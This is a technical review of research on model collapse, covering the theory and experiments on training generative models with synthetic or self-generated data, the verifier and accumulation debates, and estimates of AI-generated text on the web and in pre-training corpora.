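In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and generated digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With unbiased sampling, both quality and diversity fell.

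People who use image generators usually want good pictures more than varied ones, so they discard bad results or adjust a setting that keeps samples near the most typical images. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias with a number λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and 0 means producing only the most typical outputs. With λ below 1, precision rose but recall fell faster. The diffusion model's digits stayed legible but converged toward a single version of each.

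Such a bias can reduce diversity much faster than the chance effects of sampling. For a bell curve, Alemohammad and colleagues multiply the variance by λ before drawing each batch. With λ = 0.7 and an unbiased estimate of the variance, the expected variance falls to 0.49 of its original value after two generations, regardless of batch size. This figure doesn't apply to image generators, where λ is defined differently, but the example shows why a larger dataset may not slow the loss of diversity.

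Keeping the original images slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the StyleGAN2 experiment, each generation trained on all 70,000 real photographs and another 70,000 images generated by each earlier model, so the share of real photographs fell from half in the second generation to one-sixth in the sixth. In the digit experiment, the diffusion model trained on equal numbers of real images and images from the latest model, and the distance between its images and the real data also grew.

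In the loop with fresh data, by contrast, performance levelled off after a few generations. The final level depended on the amounts of real and generated data and on λ, but not on how good the first model had been. A modest amount of generated data could even help, because it carried information from real images that earlier models had seen. In simulations with bell curves, biased sampling limited how much generated data the loop could use before performance suffered. With unbiased sampling, generated data always seemed to help, though Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether this holds for other models.

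### Lost tails and scaling laws

Developers had come to rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculated what happens to these laws when the training data lack rare items.

They treat knowledge as a list of facts or skills ranked by frequency, where the *i*-th item occurs with probability proportional to *i* to the power −β, and β is greater than 1. An idealised learner gets every item it has seen at least once right and all others wrong, so its error is the total probability of the items it hasn't seen. With *T* real examples, this error is proportional to *T* to the power −(1 − 1/β). For β = 3/2 the exponent is −1/3, so eight times as much data halves the error.

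If the generated data contain only the *k* most common items, the error becomes

$$E \asymp T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)},$$

where ≍ means equal up to constant factors. More data reduces only the first term. A generator that learned from *T*₀ real examples will have encountered items down to a rank of about *T*₀ to the power 1/β. With a million examples and β = 3/2, that is about the 10,000th item. The rarer items make up only about 0.8% of real data, but a new model will get them wrong however much generated data it trains on. After *n* such generations, the second term is about *n* times as large, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

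Common ways of generating text cut the tail further. Nucleus sampling, for example, samples only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. Lowering the temperature, a setting for randomness, makes probable tokens even more probable. If generation only thins the tail without cutting it off, the theory predicts that error will keep falling with more data, but more slowly.

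The same theory predicts that error can recover if some of the data are real. If a share π of the examples is real, error still levels off for a while, but starts falling again once *T* exceeds roughly *k* to the power β, divided by π. In the example, with 2% real data, this happens at around 50 million examples, a million of which are real. From then on, the generated data no longer help, and error falls as it would with the real examples alone. This strict result applies only when each question has one right answer. When a model must learn probabilities, as with ordinary text, training on a mixture leaves an error that more of the same mixture can't remove.

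Dohmatob and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a much larger model than OPT-125M. They fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia, had it rewrite the last 32 tokens of each using nucleus sampling and a slightly lowered temperature, and fine-tuned again on the result. Adding more data from the first generated dataset still helped, but less than adding real data did. The second generated dataset was much less useful. Mixing in a random 2% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

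They also trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With real data, it learned new divisors in sudden bursts. A model trained only on generated answers failed to learn some of these divisors, which suggests that a seemingly smooth loss of rare data can eliminate particular skills completely.

### What people concluded in 2024

Much of the public discussion treated these results as a forecast for the whole web. Rice University's press release, *Breaking MAD*, was subtitled "Generative AI could break the internet". The newsletter article *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* asked whether training on generated output could doom AI's future. ScienceAlert's *Cannibal AIs could risk digital mad cow disease without fresh data* quoted Richard Baraniuk, who led the Rice group, as saying that the disorder could "poison the data quality and diversity of the entire internet".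 He had called this one doomsday scenario that could occur if the disorder were left uncontrolled for many generations.

Researchers were also pessimistic, but about the narrower case of a closed loop, in which models train on synthetic data with no outside knowledge. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating degradation, where performance levels off below that of the first model, from preventing it, where later models are at least as good as the first. It reports that nobody had yet found a way to prevent degradation in a closed loop. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and report that researchers generally consider it irreversible.

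The loss of an event is "irreversible" only within a closed loop, because developers who have kept the original data can train on it again. In the fresh-data experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues, the quality of the starting model stopped mattering after a few generations, which suggests that new real data can make up for even a poor one.

The proofs of inevitable collapse also assume that each generation's data fully replace what came before, whereas old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. Shumailov and colleagues' diagram shows generated data being added to earlier data, but their theorems cover only replacement. In April 2024, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* challenged the replacement assumption by letting real and generated data accumulate. The augmentation experiments at Rice had already relaxed that assumption and still found a decline, so the effect of keeping old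 data remained in dispute.

None of the main experiments used a verifier to remove wrong or incoherent output, so they provide little evidence about loops that check their data for correctness. They selected output through beam search, nucleus sampling or λ, which favoured typical output and so tended to reduce variety. People who publish generated text often choose and correct it first, which may add outside information but may also favour typical output.

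Finally, the evidence came from small models or from fine-tuning. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily reproduce their results with larger language models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the environmental impact. The largest model in these three studies was Llama 2, which Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. In 2024, the prediction that future versions of GPT would collapse was therefore an extrapolation from much smaller experiments, in which generated data made up most or all of the training set.

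## Whether collapse is inevitable (2024–2026)

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each new model on the real data and all earlier models' output, instead of replacing old data with new output. They proved that in a simple case the error then stays below a fixed limit. Other researchers showed that such an error can still be much higher than necessary, so part of the dispute has been about what to compare a model with.

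### Keeping the old data

The proof concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* features. Each real observation is the weighted sum under the true weights *w\**, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* real observations. It then predicts a value for each of the same *T* inputs and adds fresh noise with the same variance to produce the next batch of training data.

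The noise in batch *i* causes an error *e_i* in the weights fitted to it. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the expected squared size of this error is

$$u = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

Under replacement, each model's weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new error, so ŵ_n = ŵ_{n−1} + e_n. The errors are independent, so after *n* generations the expected squared error is *n* times *u*. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had proved this linear growth two months earlier, in *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024).

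Under accumulation, the batches all have the same inputs, so a fit to *n* of them is the average of *n* separate fits. Batch *i* came from model *i* − 1, which gives

$$\hat w_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat w_{i-1} + e_i\right), \qquad \hat w_0 = w^*.$$

Multiplying by *n*, and subtracting the matching equation for the previous generation, leaves

$$n\hat w_n - (n-1)\hat w_{n-1} = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

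The new error is divided by *n* because the new batch makes up only one *n*th of the data. The expected squared error is therefore

$$u\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,u \approx 1.64\,u.$$

The table gives the error as a multiple of *u*. The middle column is for a loop that discards old data but generates ever larger batches, so its training set is as large as the accumulated one.

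| Generations | Replace | Replace, with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Growing the batches slows the increase to roughly the logarithm of *n*, and growing them even faster would stop it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* gives an example in which every fit also has a small systematic bias. The batches must then grow faster than the square of the generation number, so the tenth would have to be over 100 times as large as the first. *Model Collapse Demystified* describes such growth as using extra data and training to hold off the deterioration rather than avoiding collapse.

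The π²/6 bound depends on several simplifying assumptions: the model has the correct form, there are more observations than weights, the noise never changes, and every generation adds the same amount of data. The inputs also stay real, because the models generate only the corresponding outputs, whereas a language model may generate entire documents.

Apratim Dey and David Donoho extended the analysis to a wider class of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), but the analysis does not hold for every model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions for which maximum likelihood works well on *n* real samples but can fail once *n* generated samples are added. These distributions can concentrate probability in an extremely narrow interval. The second fit may place that interval around a single generated point because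 this raises the likelihood so much, even though all the real data remain in the training set. The families are artificial, and each *n* may need a different one, but they show that keeping the real data is not enough without a further assumption about the model.

### Tests on neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch in each generation, unlike the best-known earlier experiments on text. Their starting data was TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the models' loss on test stories. Loss here is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

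| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, generating at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 design, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 design, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the smallest model's training data raised its perplexity from about 6.2 to 10.9, while accumulating data lowered it to 5.7. Replacing the data with as much generated text as the accumulated total still raised the loss, to 2.18. A low temperature, which favours typical text, made replacement far more damaging but hardly affected accumulation.

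The improvement under accumulation probably came from longer training rather than from anything the models learned from their own stories. Each model made one pass over its data, so the fourth generation trained for four times as many steps as the first. In a version of the experiment with a fifth of the stories, four generations of accumulated data reduced the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but three passes over the real stories alone reduced it to 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the stories had fewer rare words and facts to lose than ordinary text.

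The results for other kinds of data were less uniform. A diffusion model of molecular shapes kept roughly the same error for eight generations when data accumulated. An image model trained on photographs of faces got worse even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. It stopped generating details such as glasses, but could still reproduce them from a photograph that contained them. Average error can therefore stay under control while a model's output loses some variety.

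### The three Nature settings again

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the three types of experiment that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. In all three, replacing the earlier data with model output caused collapse, and adding the output to the earlier data prevented it.

For bell curves, the effect of accumulation is easy to calculate. With *n* samples per generation, replacement multiplies the expected maximum-likelihood variance by 1 − 1/*n* every time. With accumulation, the factor in generation *k* is only 1 − 1/(*nk*²), and the product of all these factors is the limit that Kazdan and colleagues report:

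$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] \to \sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}.$$

For *n* = 100, the variance settles on average at 98.4% of its original value instead of shrinking to zero.

Another setting used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every data point and adds up the bumps. Accumulating synthetic data sometimes worked better than using the real data alone, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. If the bumps have a fixed width, the error eventually grows without limit even when data accumulate, but extremely slowly.

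Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. These models are much larger than the OPT-125M used in the original experiment, and the data are different, so this tests the same idea but is not an exact replication.

Full accumulation requires more computing power with each generation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed budget, under which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. Real data make up a shrinking share of that sample. In five settings, the error was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. As of a 2025 review of the field by Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody had proved that it must level off.

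### When a small synthetic share does harm

In October 2024 Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They also studied linear regression, but asked how much a model gains from a larger dataset when a fixed share of it is synthetic. With *n* observations, of which a share *p*₂ is synthetic, the error of a model with few weights relative to *n* is approximately

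$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2 c^2,$$

where *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. More data reduces only the first term. Suppose σ² = 1, *d* = 100 and *c*² = 1. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, and the two terms are equal at a million observations. Ten times as much data would then reduce the total error by only 45%, compared with 90% if all the data were real. If 10% is synthetic, the second term is 0.01, and the two terms are equal at just 10,000 observations.

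This result assumes that the synthetic data stay equally bad as the dataset grows, which is reasonable for text from a fixed older model. If the generator also improves as real data arrive, *c*² falls, and so does the lowest achievable error.

In one experiment, Kazdan and colleagues found similar evidence by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse, and some purely real datasets were more useful than mixtures containing ten times as many real examples. With fewer real examples, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones helped. But the model that generated the synthetic examples had been fine-tuned on the real dataset, so its output may have contained information from examples that the small real sets left out.

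### The same numbers, different verdicts

The two sides can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a model has collapsed, because they define collapse differently. After ten generations of the accumulating regression, the dataset contains 10*T* observations and the error is 1.55*u*. If all those observations were real, the error would be about 0.1*u*, provided *T* is much larger than *d*. The error is bounded, so there is no collapse by Gerstgrasser's definition. But the error is about 15 times as high as it would be with the same amount of real data, and nine generations of extra data have made the model slightly worse, so this is collapse by a definition based on what a model gains from more data.

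Schaeffer and colleagues trace much of the dispute to such differences. They cite the claim of Dohmatob and colleagues that mixing strategies fail unless they "asymptotically remove all but a vanishing proportion of synthetic data". This is compatible with the π²/6 bound, under which the error stays bounded even as the share of real data approaches zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also find that a paper can change definitions midway. In the OPT-125M experiment in *The Curse of Recursion*, perplexity rose and then levelled off, so the models did not collapse under three of their eight definitions. *The Curse of Recursion* called the result collapse because later models produced text that the first would never have written.

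Schaeffer and colleagues expect that error will not grow without limit if real data remain available, and that models will lose some rare content, though nobody knows how much. Their view is informed but not independent, since several of them had worked on the accumulation papers. They note that researchers had not established how accumulation affects other forms of collapse, such as lost tails. The missing glasses in the face experiment suggest that accumulation may not prevent them.

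If a model only reproduces the proportions in its training sample, the number of generations until a single outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data. They estimate that with a quadrillion tokens, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But this estimate covers only total collapse through chance. Rare items can still vanish within a generation or two, however large the dataset is.

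### How much real data is enough

Most of these experiments add no real data after the start. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyses a loop closer to the actual web, in which each generation adds new real data and new output from the latest model to all earlier data. It uses α for the share of real data in each new batch, and examines how quickly the models approach the truth compared with models trained on real data alone.

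The regression example shows why α matters. If a share α of every batch follows the true weights, the recursion for the error in the weights, δ_n = ŵ_n − *w\**, becomes

$$\delta_n = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{n}\right)\delta_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

With α = 0, this is the accumulating loop from before, whose error stays bounded but never goes away. With any positive α, the expected squared error falls to zero. When α is below one half, the error falls in proportion to *n* to the power −2α, so at α = 0.2 (20% real data), ten times as many generations reduce it by a factor of about 2.5. When α is above one half, the same increase in generations reduces the error by a factor of about ten, the same rate as with real data alone. This result is much more hopeful than that of *Strong Model Collapse*, even with a constant synthetic share, because the generator improves along with the data. It still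 assumes that new real data keep arriving and that training fits them correctly.

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo (2025) studied how little outside information is needed to prevent collapse in exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. A model that repeatedly fits its own samples by maximum likelihood collapses, but a single data point from the true source may be enough to prevent this. A prior, an initial assumption about plausible parameter values, can have the same effect because it acts like a few extra observations in every generation. This is surprising because priors hardly matter in ordinary training with plenty of data.

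Preventing permanent collapse is a low standard, however. Suppose each generation of the earlier example model trains on 100 of its own answers and one fresh answer from a source that is correct 20% of the time. Its success rate then averages 0.2 in the long run and never gets stuck at 0 or 1. But the rate has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so at any time the model may be wrong almost always, or it may be right more than half the time. Ten fresh answers per generation would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.09.

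In practice, models also train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. Real data and models that no longer change are stable sources. A group of models is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. They define collapse as error that grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data. For linear regression, and more broadly for models that minimise an average loss, they show that a model collapses if and only if it belongs to an unstable group or learns from one, directly or through other models.

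Large amounts of real data do not guarantee that a model will avoid collapse. In one example, three models learn only from one another, a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three, and all four collapse. But a model that learns only from synthetic data can avoid collapse if all of that data traces back to stable sources.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, which may take many generations. If 10% of the fourth model's data comes from the unstable group, roughly 1% (0.1²) of that group's squared error carries over to the fourth model. If the group's squared error grows by one unit per generation, it takes about 100 generations to add one unit to the fourth model's squared error. The framework also assumes that all the models are learning the same thing and that nobody filters their output.

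### Filtering the output

Yunzhen Feng and colleagues studied filtering in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), which claims that "verification is all you need". Their theory covers models trained to sort items into two classes from labels with random errors. In this setting, a small improvement in the verifier that does the filtering can turn complete failure into complete success.

If 60% of the generated labels are wrong, a verifier that accepts every correct label and half the wrong ones keeps 40 correct and 30 wrong labels out of 100. Because the mistakes are random, a model with enough data learns the majority pattern, which is now the right one. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong labels, it keeps 48 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, and the model learns the opposite of the truth. An imperfect verifier can therefore be good enough, but only if its mistakes and the generator's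 have no pattern that the model could learn.

Real verifiers often make systematic mistakes. According to Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), Amin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assuming a perfectly correct verifier. Yi, Liu and colleagues instead allow the verifier to be biased in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their version of linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the true weights, θ_c, and accepts a generated data point if it is close enough to what θ_c predicts. Each new model trains only on accepted points generated by the previous model.

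In one round, filtering removes some of the random error in the model's weights but adds some of the verifier's bias. The new model is better if the reduction in error outweighs the added bias and enough accepted data remain. Over many rounds, the model converges to θ_c if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

A simplified example shows how gains can reverse. Suppose the true weight is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.3, and the model starts at −1. Each round removes 20% of the model's distance from the verifier's estimate. After seven rounds the model is at about 0.03, but it then moves away from the true weight and ends at 0.3. That is still better than where it started, but worse than after seven rounds. If the verifier's estimate were 1.5, the model would end up worse than it began.

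Yi and colleagues tested this with an image generator given only 500 real handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network, the verifier, kept the 10% of generated digits that looked most realistic. With a verifier trained on all 60,000 real images, the distance between generated and real digits fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generated digits stopped improving earlier or got worse, and without a verifier they got much worse. So most of the improvement came from real images that only the verifier had been trained on.

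In a second test, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries and then trained on the best eighth of them. Its scores rose for several rounds and levelled off. The verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, a reference that open-ended writing lacks. Training on unfiltered summaries did not cause collapse within 15 rounds, and scores fluctuated around their starting level.

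### Self-training without outside help

Most evidence of collapse comes from small models, so a stronger model might write text good enough to learn from. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote a billion tokens, and each model was then trained further on that text alone. The models wrote either from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

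| Training text | 7B: average score | 7B: perplexity | 13B: average score | 13B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| Own text, empty prompt | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| Own text, 3 real tokens | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| Own text, 64 real tokens | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

The scores are averages over six benchmarks, and perplexity is measured on the original training text. Both got worse in every setting after three rounds, though the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity had improved after one round with an empty prompt. Selecting text by the model's own perplexity did not help either. The best of the three selections, tested for one round on the smaller model, only matched the starting score.

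In a control run, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same starting models on a billion tokens of the curated text that OLMo-2's developers had used for the next stage of training. The smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, so the training settings alone do not explain the decline. But training the larger model on more of its original data gave 65.1, slightly below its starting score, so small differences in these scores may not be meaningful.

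They call the outcome model collapse and consider it inherent to naive self-training. A loss of one or two points over three rounds is much milder than the incoherent text of the early experiments, and three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would continue. The loop also added no real documents after the start, so it does not test accumulation. The result is still good evidence that a capable model does not improve merely by training on its own unselected text.

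Nakamura and colleagues suggest that successful self-improvement elsewhere depends on outside knowledge that people supply through the pipeline. That fits the theory of filtering, since a perplexity filter uses only information already in the model. But none of their runs used an external verifier, so the experiment shows only that the loop fails without one.

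## Generated text on the web and in pre-training data (2023–2026)

OLMo-2 models got slightly worse when they trained on their own unselected text, but developers now deliberately include generated text in pre-training data, in one case about a trillion tokens. They choose the generator, the prompt and how much of the training mix is generated. They also collect generated text unknowingly from web pages, and can only estimate how much.

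### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Developers generate pre-training text in two main ways. They have a model rephrase an existing document in another style, or they have it write a new "textbook" on a given topic.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used a model to rephrase web pages and to write textbooks, starting from pages in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web. In one case, the model rewrote a cluttered shop listing for a Porsche cooling part as an encyclopedia-style article, keeping the years, the two available finishes and the claim of 100% more cooling area. For a textbook, the model turned a page into an outline for a ten-chapter book, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One such book was about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training.

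The facts in a rephrased article come from the original page, so each document adds information from outside the generator. Rephrasing can preserve a rare fact that the generator would never have produced by itself. When the generator writes a textbook from an outline, the outline supplies little more than topics. Most of the facts in the chapters therefore come from the generator's parameters, and the chapters reflect its gaps and errors.

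Rephrasing still loses some information. In a question-and-answer version of the Porsche page, the model generated a question about the stock unit's cooling area and gave the answer "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased documents averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. The models were also trained on the originals, so material that the rephrasing dropped was still available.

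Microsoft's Phi models made the textbook approach well known. In 2023 Microsoft reported that phi-1.5, a small model trained mostly on textbook-style text written by a larger model, matched models five times its size on language tasks. This was closer to learning from a teacher than to self-improvement. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers later argued that such text especially helps reasoning when more web text brings diminishing returns. They also acknowledged that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent facts.

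### How much generated text helps

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models from scratch on up to 200 billion tokens. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters. They mixed unfiltered web pages with text written by Mistral 7B, an open model, and measured loss on 15 collections of English text, including books, research papers and Wikipedia.

| Generated text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share |
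|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style rephrasing | No clear gain over web text | Similar gains at 33% and 67% | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rephrasing | No clear gain over web text | Similar gains at 33% and 67% | About 50% at small scales, falling toward 30% |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Better at 33% after about 20 billion tokens, worse at 67% | Often under 5% at small scales, rising with scale |

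The best shares are approximate. The search for them tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, although the main experiments included 33%.

At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. That speed-up excludes the computation needed to generate the text. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on one. Generating a token with Mistral 7B therefore takes about 14 billion operations, while training a 1-billion-parameter model on it takes 6 billion. If a third of the tokens are generated, the average computation per training token rises from 6 to about 10.7 billion operations, which reduces the speed-up to roughly 3 to 6 times. Developers can offset some of this extra computation by training several models on the same text.

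Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and was worse at encyclopedia-style rephrasing.

These results only partly fit the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, in which a fixed share of synthetic data limits how far more data can reduce the error. To estimate that limit for each mixture, Kang and colleagues fitted the loss as

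$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Web text alone had the highest *E*, and the mixture with one-third encyclopedia-style text had the lowest. Mixtures with textbooks came closer to the theory's predictions, with higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when data were scarce.

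One possible reason is that the theory compares synthetic data with real data that match the test data, whereas unfiltered web pages contain clutter that rephrasing removes. But clutter may do less harm than developers assume. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. Rephrasing, however, keeps much of the content that filters lose by discarding whole documents.

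The study's estimates of *E* extrapolate far beyond the models it trained, and other extrapolations suggested that generated text is less helpful to larger models. The study measured loss rather than performance on tasks. It is good evidence that a substantial share of synthetic text need not harm a model, but because it trained on generated text for only one round, it does not test whether damage builds up over generations.

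### What developers report using

*KORMo* (2025), the report on an open Korean-English model, lists about 3.46 trillion pre-training tokens. A trillion of them, or 29%, came from one collection of text that a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model generated from high-quality web pages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including new synthetic data from its developer's own models and from stronger open models.

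Developers also use rephrasing to make use of text they would otherwise reject. For the German model in *From Data to Device* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B rewrote 84 billion tokens of text with low educational value into 73 billion tokens in the style of textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text performed about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. Kang and colleagues had found no clear gain from rephrased text alone. The German result was more favourable, perhaps because the source text was weaker and the generator newer. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, generators and source texts, then used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens of rephrased text.

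In most of these cases, one model learned from text that a different model wrote. That other model's knowledge is an external signal, so these successes are weak evidence that a model can improve by training on its own output.

### How much of the web is generated

According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The shares measured so far are much lower, but they vary widely because researchers count different things.

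Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, ran its own detector on 900,000 English pages that its crawler first found in April 2025, with one page per website. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports that 74.2% of the pages contained some generated text, but only 2.5% were entirely generated. Law acknowledges that detectors struggle with partly generated text and gives no error rate for Ahrefs's detector.

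Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The detector Open Pangram found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of all pages had a date.

The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake. It agreed with a more accurate commercial version on 96% of pages, but the two would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages are human-written.

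Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They examined 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for both false alarms and missed AI text. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, classified whole sites, using 15 pages from each. Their method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written test sites.

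| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Law, April 2025 | New English pages with any generated text | 74.2% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English pages of any age with significant signs of AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pages in all languages, corrected for errors | 24% |
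| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English-only pages, corrected for errors | 32.8% |
| He and Govindan, January–July 2026 | English sites made up mostly of generated text | 20.9% |

The gap between the 10% and 32.8% estimates for English pages is surprising, since both rely mainly on Open Pangram. Generated text that the detector misses explains little of the gap. If the detector catches 72.5% of generated text, as it did in benchmark tests, and wrongly flags 1% of human text, a measured 10% implies a true share of (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01), or about 13%. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text and set a different threshold for flagging a page, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

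The estimate has a credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is probably greater because the estimate depends on how well benchmark results apply to current web pages, and the second detector was barely better than chance on such pages. The upward trend is much more certain than the level.

### From pages to training tokens

The share of web pages that are generated does not determine the share of generated text in a training set, because developers also use older pages. The web collection in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* holds 240 trillion tokens, all from before 2023 and so almost entirely from before ChatGPT. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor to OLMo-2, developers started from 104 web crawls dating from 2013 to late 2024.

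Most pages then fail the filters. Simple rules removed 76% of the Olmo 3 pool before language and quality filters were applied. In the recent crawls that He and Govindan sampled, only 20.7% of pages were in English, were long enough, passed a standard quality filter and had little text repeated elsewhere on the site. Filtering could lower the share of generated text, which may be repetitive, or raise it, because generated text is usually fluent. Filters also do not reliably catch nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a page of meaningless machine text, made to trap web crawlers, ended up in the public training collection FineWeb, whose language filter gave it a 98.5% confidence score for English.

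Page length also affects how much of a corpus is generated text. Suppose a fifth of a corpus comes from 2026 crawls and the rest from before 2023, and 24% of the 2026 pages are generated but half as long as the others. If all pages pass the filters equally often, generated text makes up 13.6% of the 2026 tokens and 2.7% of the corpus. If generated pages pass twice as often as the others, their share of the corpus rises to 4.8%. Developers may also change the mix by adding books and code or repeating the sources they trust most.

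Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites contain generated text, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones. These figures include pages that a person wrote and AI only edited, which may contain as much information from outside the model as any other page.

### Do deployed models show collapse?

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that generated web text has made a deployed model worse. Benchmark scores have kept rising while the share of generated pages has grown from almost nothing. This is strong evidence against a rapid, general breakdown like those in the early experiments. But developers have also used more computing power, better-chosen data and more post-training, and the resulting improvements could hide a modest loss, especially of rare facts.

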